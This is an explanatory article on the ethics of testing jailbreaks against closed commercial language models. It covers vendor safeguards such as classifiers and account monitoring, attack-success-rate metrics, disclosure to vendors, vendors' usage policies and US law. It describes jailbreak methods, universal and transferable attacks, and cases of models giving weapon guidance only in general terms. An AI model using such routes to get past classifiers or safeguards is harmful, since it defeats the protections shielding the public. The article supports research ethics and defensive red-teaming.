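# Testing jailbreaks on closed commercial AI models: research ethics, disclosure to vendors and the review of ethics statements

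## What it means to test a jailbreak on a commercial model

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce material its safeguards are meant to block. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the large language models they sell to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Researchers outside these companies measure how often the refusals fail and publish the failure rates, generally naming the products. Such a study is both an experiment and an attack on a service while the public is using it. If the attack works, the researchers have a method that others could use to do harm, and they have to decide whom to tell and when.

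### The product and its safeguards

A closed commercial model is one that outsiders can use only through its maker's website or programming interface, without access to its weights, the billions of numbers that encode what the model learned in training. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the maker cannot repair or recall the copies. Someone testing a closed model is bound by the vendor's contract and must send every request through the vendor's servers, from an account the vendor can close. The vendor can also change the product overnight, which may make earlier results impossible to repeat.

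Vendors generally use several layers of safeguards. The innermost is refusal training, in which the vendor rewards the model during development for declining harmful requests, so that the tendency to refuse is encoded in its weights.

A vendor may place filters around the model, usually smaller models called classifiers that check the traffic and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output as it is generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the input filter with one that checks the output together with the request, because some answers look harmless only when read alone. It also splits the work into two stages. The first check screens all traffic, and a classifier that needs more compute examines only what the first check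 flags. In the finished version, the first check uses the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. That system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor, which had limited the older system's use in practice. The classifiers tested in the 2026 paper cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A request about defamation or fraud may meet other filters or none, so how well a product is defended depends a good deal on the subject of the request.

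The outermost layer is account monitoring, in which the vendor looks at what a customer does over days or weeks and can warn, restrict or ban the account. This layer affects researchers most directly, because someone who sends thousands of forbidden requests for a paper looks much like someone who wants the answers.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the usual setting, called black-box, in which the attacker controls only the prompt and has no access to the weights, the internal mechanisms or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a vendor or developer places ahead of the conversation). When a request is refused, the tester often cannot tell whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it. An outsider also usually cannot know whether the vendor changed something between two runs, or whether its staff had already seen the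 same attack from other customers. The tester therefore measures the whole system, including the system prompt and any filters, as it was on the day of the test.

### What a study measures

Most studies follow similar steps. The researchers list forbidden requests, apply one or more attacks to each, send the resulting prompts to several target models, have a judge decide which answers count as successes, and report the success rates in a table.

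A large recent example is the benchmark that Maple and colleagues built for MLCommons, an industry consortium. It has 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy and child sexual exploitation. The team ran twelve known attacks and reported results for eleven. They tested eight open-weight models, but a study of closed models has the same design, with the vendor's interface in place of the downloaded weights. They sent each request to each model twice, once in plain form and once under attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Comparing the two runs also showed that three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, which the team could not have found by testing only the attacked requests. That drop might reflect real robustness, a failure to understand the altered request, or a tendency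 to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

The percentage in such tables is usually the attack success rate: the share of forbidden test requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the common version. Take n requests and allow up to K tries at each. Let J be the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

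ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one try t ≤ K ]

where qᵢ is the i-th request and yᵢₜ is the model's answer to it on try t. The bracket contributes 1 if any of the tries succeeds and 0 if none does. So an attack that gets through on 32 of 50 requests scores 64%, and a request that the model refused nine times and answered on the tenth counts as a full success. The rate is a fraction of requests and not of answers.

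The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Expert human judges are expensive, and a modern study may produce thousands of answers, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out, so most teams automate the job. The crudest automatic judge searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success when it finds none. A more careful method uses a language model to assess the answer against written criteria, such as whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Cunningham and colleagues went further and compared each answer with a response to the same questions from a model without safeguards, counting it as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme. These methods define success differently, and the choice between them can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and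 colleagues report one family of attacks that scored 96.0% with a phrase-matching judge and 2.7% with a language-model judge.

Some jailbreaks work for one question and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works consistently across a wide range of forbidden requests. It is much more worrying because once somebody has found it, the next user needs little skill. Definitions of "universal" vary. Cunningham and colleagues require only that a strategy defeat the safeguards on a majority of the target questions within one domain, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, refer to a wide variety of harmful queries.

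Reports differ on how common universal jailbreaks are. In the work that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours, and none of them got the finished system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them in which combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks against two of the four frontier models tested. The two results are compatible because the first comes from a vendor testing its own defence on a narrow set of subjects, while the second covers several vendors' products and includes two models on which the techniques did not produce universal jailbreaks.

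### The people involved

The researchers may be academics, non-profit staff or hobbyists with an account. They want to know whether the safeguards hold, and most also want to publish. The vendors want to hear about weaknesses before criminals do, but they also want to protect their reputations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company which advertises how well its models withstand outside testing has a motive to play down a successful attack. Both report frustrating experiences trying to get findings to vendors, so they aren't neutral, but the incentive they describe seems real.

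Users are at risk if a product can be used for fraud or abuse, but they are also worse off when a vendor responds to a paper by tightening its filters so much that the model refuses legitimate questions. Many users are businesses that have built their own products on the model and can do little about its weaknesses.

Misuse could also harm people who may not be customers and will probably never hear of the study. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Such cases make it harder to treat misuse as hypothetical, though they don't show how much a given paper adds to what such a group already knows.

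Reviewers are the last to get involved. They decide whether a conference accepts the paper, and security conferences now ask them to consider its ethics too. University ethics boards exist to protect human research subjects, so they may not provide an earlier check. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, citing earlier work, that such boards may decline to review a project about disclosing vulnerabilities, or lack the expertise for it. A jailbreak study with no human participants can therefore reach the conference before anyone outside the team has examined its risks.

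### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Software researchers have had to decide what to do with dangerous findings for decades. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, two of those involved in the response then urged the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to set up an emergency team that could act at any hour. The Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November. Its successor, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), has passed reports between finders and vendors ever since. After long quarrels between researchers who wanted to publish and vendors who wanted silence, coordinated disclosure became the norm for this work. The finder tells the affected vendor first and publishes after an agreed or announced delay,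 called the embargo. Most papers on jailbreaks call this responsible disclosure. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the centre's staff reduce the process to two questions: what to do with the information and who else to tell. Whoever holds a finding keeps asking them until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". They write that most vendors and researchers have settled into a reasonable routine for ordinary software.

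The roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure carry over to AI fairly easily. The CERT Coordination Center's *CVD in a Nutshell* distinguishes the finder, who identifies the vulnerability, the reporter, who notifies the vendor, the deployer, who has to install the remedy, and the coordinator, who helps the others respond. In a jailbreak study, the same team is normally both finder and reporter. With a closed model, the vendor is also, in large part, the deployer. This should make the response easier, because the vendor can protect its direct customers at once by changing its own servers.

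A jailbreak often can't be patched like a coding error, by rewriting the faulty lines, because refusal is a learned tendency spread across the whole model. A vendor can retrain the model or adjust a filter to make an attack less likely to work, but this may not remove the cause and may also block innocent requests. How serious this difficulty is remains in dispute, and the answer may depend on the attack. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across disciplines, which is part of its case for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

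A jailbreak may also work on several vendors' models. CERT/CC met an early form of this problem when it published a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, are open to manipulated inputs. Its staff could not say whom to notify. The inventors of the method had not deployed anything, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. With commercial language models the vendors are at least easy to name, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that those who receive a report do not by default share it with others, so the finder has to write to each affected company separately. (Longpre and colleagues call these "universal flaws". They mean flaws that reach across many systems, whereas a universal jailbreak reaches across many requests and may affect only one product.)

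Partly for these reasons, writers on AI tend to prefer "flaw" to "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw, roughly, as any condition or behaviour that allows the violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intends harm or has yet suffered it. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a disclosure process based on this broader definition, arguing that reporting of harms from AI has so far been largely ad hoc.

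### The four principles of the Menlo Report

Coordinated disclosure governs what happens after a discovery. For the research as a whole, security researchers usually turn to *The Menlo Report* (2012), which a working group led by Erin Kenneally and David Dittrich wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The group took three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American document on the ethics of medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth. The group asked researchers to begin by listing everyone the work might affect. Its own list includes malicious actors, whose interests a researcher considers only to thwart them.

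*Respect for persons* requires that people take part in research voluntarily and with informed consent, and it extends to people who are affected by the research but are not its targets. This principle can apply to jailbreak studies. For example, if a team pays annotators to read a model's answers about suicide or sexual violence and mark the harmful ones, the annotators should know what they will be reading before they agree, and should be able to stop.

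*Beneficence* means avoiding harm and systematically weighing probable harms against probable benefits. Suppose an attack gets a model to start writing instructions for a chemical weapon. The team needs to show that the safeguard failed, which may not require the complete instructions. Each further detail it collects adds risk but little knowledge.

*Justice* concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The working group applied this to the open publication of vulnerabilities, where attackers may exploit the information faster than defenders can act on it. A team that posts a working jailbreak on the day it finds it gets immediate credit, while the burdens fall on the vendor's engineers and the people targeted by those who misuse it.

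Under *Respect for law and public interest*, researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. This principle applies directly to jailbreak research, because probing a model for harmful output generally breaks the vendor's usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may ask. The working group allowed for exceptions to such rules. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, it wanted researchers to have an "ethically defensible justification" and to accept the consequences. A tester who goes ahead should therefore have read the policy and be able to explain in print why the study was worth breaching it.

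The principles are broad enough that two careful teams could apply them to the same jailbreak and reach different decisions about publishing it. Their official standing has also weakened. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security has marked the document as archived and named no replacement, although security researchers still treat it as the de facto reference and conferences refer authors to it.

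## The arguments for attacking a live product and publishing the result

Jailbreak papers tend to justify breaching the vendor's usage policy, and publishing results that might help attackers, in a paragraph or two near the end. Five arguments come up: the paper adds little harm, it helps defenders, the question can only be answered by testing the live product, the public needs figures the vendor didn't produce, and current models are too weak for a jailbreak to do great damage. Even a good reason for sending prompts to a live product may not justify publishing them.

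### Little added harm

Marginal harm is the expected harm that publishing a paper adds beyond what attackers could already cause without it. Only this added harm counts against publishing, and authors who use this argument claim that it is close to zero.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, gave an early and fairly complete version. They had built a tool that generates jailbreak prompts automatically and tried it on several commercial models. Their ethics section runs roughly as follows:

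1. The methods are straightforward, and earlier papers had alluded to them.
2. Any team with enough dedication and resources could do something similar.
3. Jailbreak prompts that people have written by hand already work well.
4. So the incremental harm is "currently minimal", while developers gain a way to test their models.

Hand-written prompts were plentiful. Shen, Backes and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts dating from December 2022 onwards. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, make a broader version of the argument. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can also download an uncensored model, or fine-tune another (train it a little further) until it stops refusing, so one more jailbreak changes little.

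The 2023 version is hard to reconcile with the same paper's introduction, where Yu and colleagues call their tool, to the best of their knowledge, the most effective and universal black-box approach against the models they tested. They report success rates of 90% against Claude 2 and 95% against PaLM 2, and complain that writing jailbreaks by hand takes time and expertise, which the tool largely saves. They are therefore asking reviewers to accept both that the method beats everything available and that it gives attackers almost nothing new. The tool did beat hand-written prompts on every model in the team's comparison, but that is good evidence of novelty and rather poor evidence of harmlessness.

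An old prompt on a forum isn't much use to an attacker if the vendor has since blocked it. Yu and colleagues describe a jailbreak prompt that stopped working when OpenAI updated ChatGPT and worked again after they modified the prompt. H₀ should therefore include only what still works against the current product, which may be far less than everything ever posted.

One reply is that a paper can explain something new without making attackers more capable. Broomfield and colleagues, for example, say that their jailbreaks are no more powerful than existing ones and that they wanted to understand why models treat equivalent requests differently. This seems a fair defence, but only for papers that don't also claim a record success rate.

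In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post on the ICLR machine-learning conference's Blogposts site, Rando complains that researchers keep writing incremental papers that take a known weakness and raise the success rate by a few points. He compares this to the competition around ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, and thinks such papers teach the field little about how safeguards fail. If he's right, the papers with the strongest case that they add no harm often have the least benefit. Some of his colleagues answered that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see the effort go to more promising problems. Newcomers can also learn on open-weight models, so this benefit is a weak reason for testing a live product.

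Researchers who argue that their attack adds little marginal harm can at least make the claim checkable by running the best public method they can find against the same product in the same week and reporting the difference. If the new method does much better, they need another argument.

### Help for defenders

Vendors can't repair weaknesses they don't know about, so finding them helps the people who defend the system. This argument holds only if the vendor doesn't already know about the weakness, someone reports it, and the vendor can and does act on it before many attackers have used the paper.

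Some papers claim that publishing an attack will improve security but don't mention telling the vendor first. Without advance notice, attackers learn of the method as soon as the vendor does. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a successful attack on GPT-4. Its ethics statement expresses the hope that the work will encourage developers to strengthen their security, but doesn't mention telling OpenAI or anyone else. OpenAI's researcher access programme partly supported the work, so the company may well have known, but readers can't tell from the statement. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that they had told the vendors of the closed models before publishing.

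The case is harder when a researcher notifies the vendor and nothing happens. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a report of a universal jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the report contained screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If a vendor ignores reports, a published paper mainly informs people who cannot fix the problem.

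Publicity may push a vendor to act when private reports don't. After the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened an unusually transparent channel for reporting such jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why. But this is a single case, and the pressure came from a government.

The other reply is that vendors aren't the only defenders. Businesses that build on a commercial model can put their own filter in front of it. Broomfield and colleagues developed one that restates each request in plain English and checks whether the model would refuse the restatement. In tests with GPT-4o, the filter cut the success rate of the two kinds of attack that had worked best against that model from 44% to 6%, but the share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 13% to 17%. The filter may do worse on attacks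 its designers didn't already know. Even so, a customer could adopt it without waiting for OpenAI, and building it required some knowledge of the attacks. Where this kind of defence is possible, there is a case for sharing some technical detail beyond the vendor.

### When only the live product will do

Anyone can attack an open-weight model on their own computer without breaking a commercial vendor's usage policy or involving a service that others depend on. To justify testing the live product instead, a researcher has to show that the research question is about that product and that an answer from another model wouldn't apply to it.

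There is decent evidence that results from one model often don't carry over to another. Lin and colleagues tried an older attack, developed on one open-weight model, on several others. It succeeded on more than 90% of requests against two of the model families and on fewer than 3% against another. None of these models had a vendor's filters around it. If results vary that much between bare models, a result on one of them is weak evidence of how a commercial product with several layers of safeguards would respond.

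Even a tester with a copy of a model's weights may not be able to tell how the live product would respond to a given attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 is far better at skills such as exploit development.

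Rando has noticed the same development and regrets it. He thinks systems have become more robust in practice mostly because vendors now surround their models with other components. This protects users but makes it harder for researchers to evaluate the products and to learn whether anyone has solved the underlying problem.

His post also suggests an objection. Many jailbreak papers are mainly about a technique, or about why refusal training fails, and add a few commercial models to the results. Including those models attracts attention, but it may add little to the finding, and it makes the experiment harder to repeat. Rando would still test production models when a new kind of system creates a new kind of threat, and would aim attacks at defences whose makers claim they are robust.

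Researchers can check whether a study needs the live product by writing the planned paper's main conclusion in one sentence and asking whether results on open-weight models would still support it. If they would, a substitute will do. If not, the researchers identify which missing component makes the difference, and they need the live product only if they can't build a reasonable copy of it.

| Main conclusion of the study | Would a substitute do? |
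|---|---|
| Attack A needs fewer attempts than attack B | Yes. Open-weight models allow a fair comparison that others can repeat. |
| Refusal training fails when the form of a request changes | Yes, if several open-weight models show the same failure. |
| Filters on answers catch attacks that filters on requests miss | Usually. The team can put both filters around an open-weight model. |
| Fable 5's biology classifier stops the jailbreaks now in public use | No. Only Anthropic runs that classifier. |
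| Customers of three named vendors face similar risks | No. The conclusion is about those products. |

A team can also split the work, developing the attack on open-weight models and sending only a short confirmation run to the vendor. Yu and colleagues used 80,000 queries in total to develop prompts on ChatGPT and two open-weight models, and with a split design very few of those would have had to go to ChatGPT. However, attacks developed elsewhere may fail on the live product for the reasons Lin and colleagues give, which would make the product look safer than it is against direct attacks. That is probably acceptable for a paper about a general weakness, but a study meant to show how much protection a particular vendor offers could be misleading if it relied on this design alone.

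### Figures from outside the vendor

A hospital or a bank that builds on a commercial model depends on safeguards it can't inspect. In the June card, Anthropic says its evidence suggests breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That may be true, but Anthropic chose which tests to run and which results to publish, and it gains customers if the results look good. The argument from public accountability is that people who rely on such a claim, or who would suffer if it were wrong, should have at least some figures from a source with no stake in the result.

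Outside observers have found that there is currently little such evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Summer 2026 Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has expert panels grade AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that the index associates with "little external input", and Meta and SpaceXAI received lower grades.

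A vendor could answer that it already lets outsiders test its models. Anthropic's card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from an external bug bounty. These testers have the vendor's consent, may have better access than a customer with an ordinary account, and don't have to publish a working attack.

Some scrutiny requires no attack. MCNAIR, for instance, posted a review of the evaluations behind Anthropic's judgment that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, falls short of the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. An amateur study with a poor judge could also misinform the public more than the vendor does. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of two judges shows how misleading such a study can be.

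These points are reasonable, but uninvited tests are still needed. Invited testers work on the vendor's terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic run for biological and chemical jailbreaks forbid participants to publish without consent. A reviewer working from published documents can find holes in the vendor's reasoning, but will have trouble finding a failure that the vendor never tested for. The complaint about quality is a reason to do outside studies properly. An outside study can add something that the vendor's own card can't if it names the product and version, gives the dates, and describes its judge well enough for others to challenge it.

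Accountability doesn't require much detail about the attack. A customer choosing between two products needs to know how often each one fails and on what kinds of requests. Most customers would have little use for the prompts.

### Models too weak to do great harm

The last argument is that if a model can't contribute much to a catastrophe, removing its safeguards can't either. Broomfield and colleagues, who tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in 2025 that language models on their own were "not yet sufficiently capable to carry out harmful instructions in extremely harmful ways". They concluded that researchers should find and fix the weaknesses before more capable systems arrive. This argument is temporary, because its force depends on how capable models have become since then.

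Anthropic judges its newest models quite differently. In the June card, it treats Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". Under the definitions in its September card for Mythos 5.1, a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. In June the company said the judgment that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5 has the same weights, so its classifiers are a large part of what keeps that help from the general public.

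The launch post for Fable 5 also bears on marginal harm, because Anthropic describes the risk there as information or advice that malicious actors couldn't have got from other sources. This weakens the argument that attackers can always download an uncensored model. A freely available model is a substitute for a jailbroken commercial one only if it is about as capable. For the strongest commercial models, authors would have to show that an uncensored model is about as capable, not just mention that such models exist.

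The best experimental evidence on the other side is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025, to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which gave them roughly the same access as someone with a jailbreak that always works.

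Access to the models made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models often produced wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In surveys beforehand, experts had predicted a completion rate of 27% and experienced forecasters 12%.

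There were some signs of a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also made more progress at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and a substantial one.

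So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If one more person with the models had succeeded, the two rates would have been practically equal. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The tasks were also separate exercises in an equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test obtaining materials or setting up the facility. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, citing newer biology tools and users who will get better at getting help from the models.

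The trial probably doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgment. It measured how well novices could do hands-on work with the models of mid-2025, while Anthropic was judging a model released a year later and was most worried about well-resourced groups, which may already have trained staff and need help with harder problems. The trial is stronger evidence in that its organisers observed people doing physical work and did not sell the models. Anthropic's judgment is more recent and covers the more dangerous users, but it is a company's assessment of its own product. Together they suggest that a jailbreak of a 2025 model gave the average novice little practical help with this kind of work, but they don't support the same claim about experts using the strongest models of 2026.

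The answer also differs between current products. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that its less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. Researchers who study that model can still make a version of the low-capability argument. The argument was always weak for harms that don't involve weapons, because writing a threatening message or a fraudulent letter takes no scientific skill and an older model can do it. For these harms, authors have to rely on the other four arguments.

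Broomfield and colleagues' paper raises a further difficulty with publishing a method on these grounds. Broomfield and colleagues looked for attacks that work on more than one model, since a weakness many models share is more interesting scientifically. Such an attack might also work on a later, more capable model. The limited capability of the models tested in 2025 limits the harm from the experiment itself, but it doesn't limit the harm from a published method as much.

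### What each argument licenses

Researchers decide separately whether to run the attack on the live product, whether to publish how often the attack worked, and whether to publish how it worked.

| Argument | Running the test | Publishing the rate | Publishing the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little added harm | Gives no reason to | Removes an objection | Removes an objection if a public method already works as well on the current product |
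| Help for defenders | Yes, if someone able to act will receive the result | Yes, where customers can respond to it | To the vendor first, and more widely where other defenders need the detail |
| Necessity | Yes, if no substitute would support the conclusion | No bearing | No bearing |
| Public accountability | Yes, if no adequate independent figures exist | Yes, with the product named | Only as far as others need it to check the result |
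| Low capability | Removes an objection for a given model and kind of harm | The same | Weak, because the method may work on later models |

An ethics statement that relies only on marginal harm and low capability leaves out half of the justification, even if everything in it is true. Both are reasons to think the study won't do much damage, but a full justification also includes a reason to do the study.

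The arguments from necessity and accountability together make a good case for testing a live product and publishing the jailbreak success rate. Publishing can help attackers, who can use a table of named products to choose which one to try first. But they need much more than that to succeed, and customers can use the same table to avoid the weakest product.

Publishing the method is harder to justify. The case is strongest when the vendor has had notice and time to act, and other defenders need the details to protect themselves. Otherwise, the authors should be able to show that the method adds little to the jailbreaks that already work. If a paper shows only that the live test was necessary, that justifies running the experiment and perhaps publishing the headline success rate. The paper can report both without printing any working prompts. Readers may doubt a rate they can't reproduce,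 but the authors can let an independent team check it privately.

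## Permission: usage policies, the law and safe harbours

A team may have a good reason to test a live product but no permission to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from jailbreaking their models without the vendor's agreement. Testers who do so may lose their accounts, and their colleagues may lose access too. They may also face a legal claim, though that seems much less likely.

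### What the vendors' terms forbid

The relevant rules are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026, version effective 20 November), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's US terms of service (2026, effective 30 July) and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Vendor | What it forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Case by case, for approved partners, and only for the approved use |
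| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, with jailbreaking as a named example | With "prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| Google | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" | "as part of our safety and bug testing programs" |

OpenAI's wording is the most direct because it explicitly mentions safety testing. The company's *Usage policies* (2025) already banned unsolicited safety tests. The sentence in the new version that allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" is part of the rules on training other models and doesn't lift that ban.

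Anthropic's exceptions for security research are just as easy to misread. They apply only to the rules they appear under, which cover breaking into computer systems. Someone hired to test a hospital's network may use Claude to look for vulnerabilities in it, but the exceptions don't permit them to jailbreak Claude. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that relax some safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes suit people who need the answers for their work, but are less useful for testing whether the ordinary safeguards hold.

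Google says in its generative AI policy that it may make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, or where public benefits substantially outweigh the harms, and its announcement of the change mentioned academic uses. But the policy includes no procedure for requesting an exception, and the newer terms of service allow jailbreaking only within Google's own programmes. Those terms also provide that service-specific rules prevail in a conflict, so a researcher could argue that the broader exception applies. It would be rash to begin a study on that basis without a written answer from Google.

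Requests for help with weapons or fraud may violate the vendor's content rules even if the model refuses them. A team that trains its own automatic judge on the answers it has collected may breach a second rule, on the use of outputs. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on its outputs without authorisation, and Google forbids using its outputs to develop machine-learning models. OpenAI's restriction is narrower and covers models meant to replace its own.

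### What a tester can lose

Losing the account is the most immediate risk. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. Google may suspend or delete the user's whole Google Account, which for many people includes their email. Google says that it notifies users of confirmed violations, that repeated violations may lead to restrictions, and that users can appeal. OpenAI also offers an appeal.

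OpenAI warns developers that repeated violations can end access for their entire organisation, so a doctoral student who sends thousands of forbidden requests through a laboratory's account may interrupt colleagues' unrelated projects. Lending the student another account after a ban could make matters worse, since Anthropic forbids customers to give access to anyone it has banned. A separate project account in the team's real name may limit the damage, but it can't protect against a ban on the whole organisation, and opening extra accounts to avoid detection is itself a breach.

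A breach could also cost the university money, because Google's terms require an organisation that uses its services to cover Google's costs, as far as the law allows, if a third party takes legal action over the organisation's breach. The person who accepted the terms for the university may not know about the research, which is a good reason to tell the research office before the study begins.

### How seven developers treated researchers in 2024

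The fullest account of these risks comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere on eight criteria:

- whether the public could use the system through a programming interface
- whether outsiders could see more than the final output
- whether the company had a researcher access programme
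- whether it had a bug bounty for security research
- whether it offered any legal safe harbour
- whether it disclosed how it enforced its rules
- whether it gave users reasons for enforcement action
- whether users could appeal

Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Researchers who wanted to study jailbreaks often had to either wait for a reply from an access programme, which might never come, or break the rules.

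Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist whose tests suggested that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Southen co-wrote the paper and his tests were about copyright, so his case shows that a vendor will act against a critic but is weaker evidence of how vendors treat people who study jailbreaks. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

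The team also collected accounts from colleagues of how the uncertainty affected their work. Some chose milder tests than the ones they thought important, or shared findings only with close contacts. Others had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its programmes. The accounts came from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do this research. As Longpre and colleagues point out, the sample excludes anyone the risks had already deterred, so it can't show how common the problem is and may well understate it.

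### The law in the United States and Belgium

A vendor's simplest legal claim against a tester would be for breach of contract. Two American statutes could add to it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Some violations are also crimes. A paying customer has permission to send prompts, but it is unclear whether sending a forbidden one exceeds that permission under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse access they already have. A jailbreak sent from a valid account looks more like misuse, which is encouraging for testers. However, the law isn't settled for AI models, and Longpre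 and colleagues note that the legal analysis of such attacks is complicated. Someone who returns through another account after a ban is in a much weaker legal position.

A company may also describe testing as hacking when that helps its legal case. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the suit dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit, so this is only weak evidence that it would sue an academic.

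In 2022 the Justice Department announced that good-faith security research "should not be charged" under the Act. It defined such research, roughly, as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, done in a way meant to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety. This policy guides federal prosecutors and doesn't stop a vendor from suing. It may also fail to cover some jailbreak studies, because getting a model to write hateful text does not obviously expose a security flaw. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

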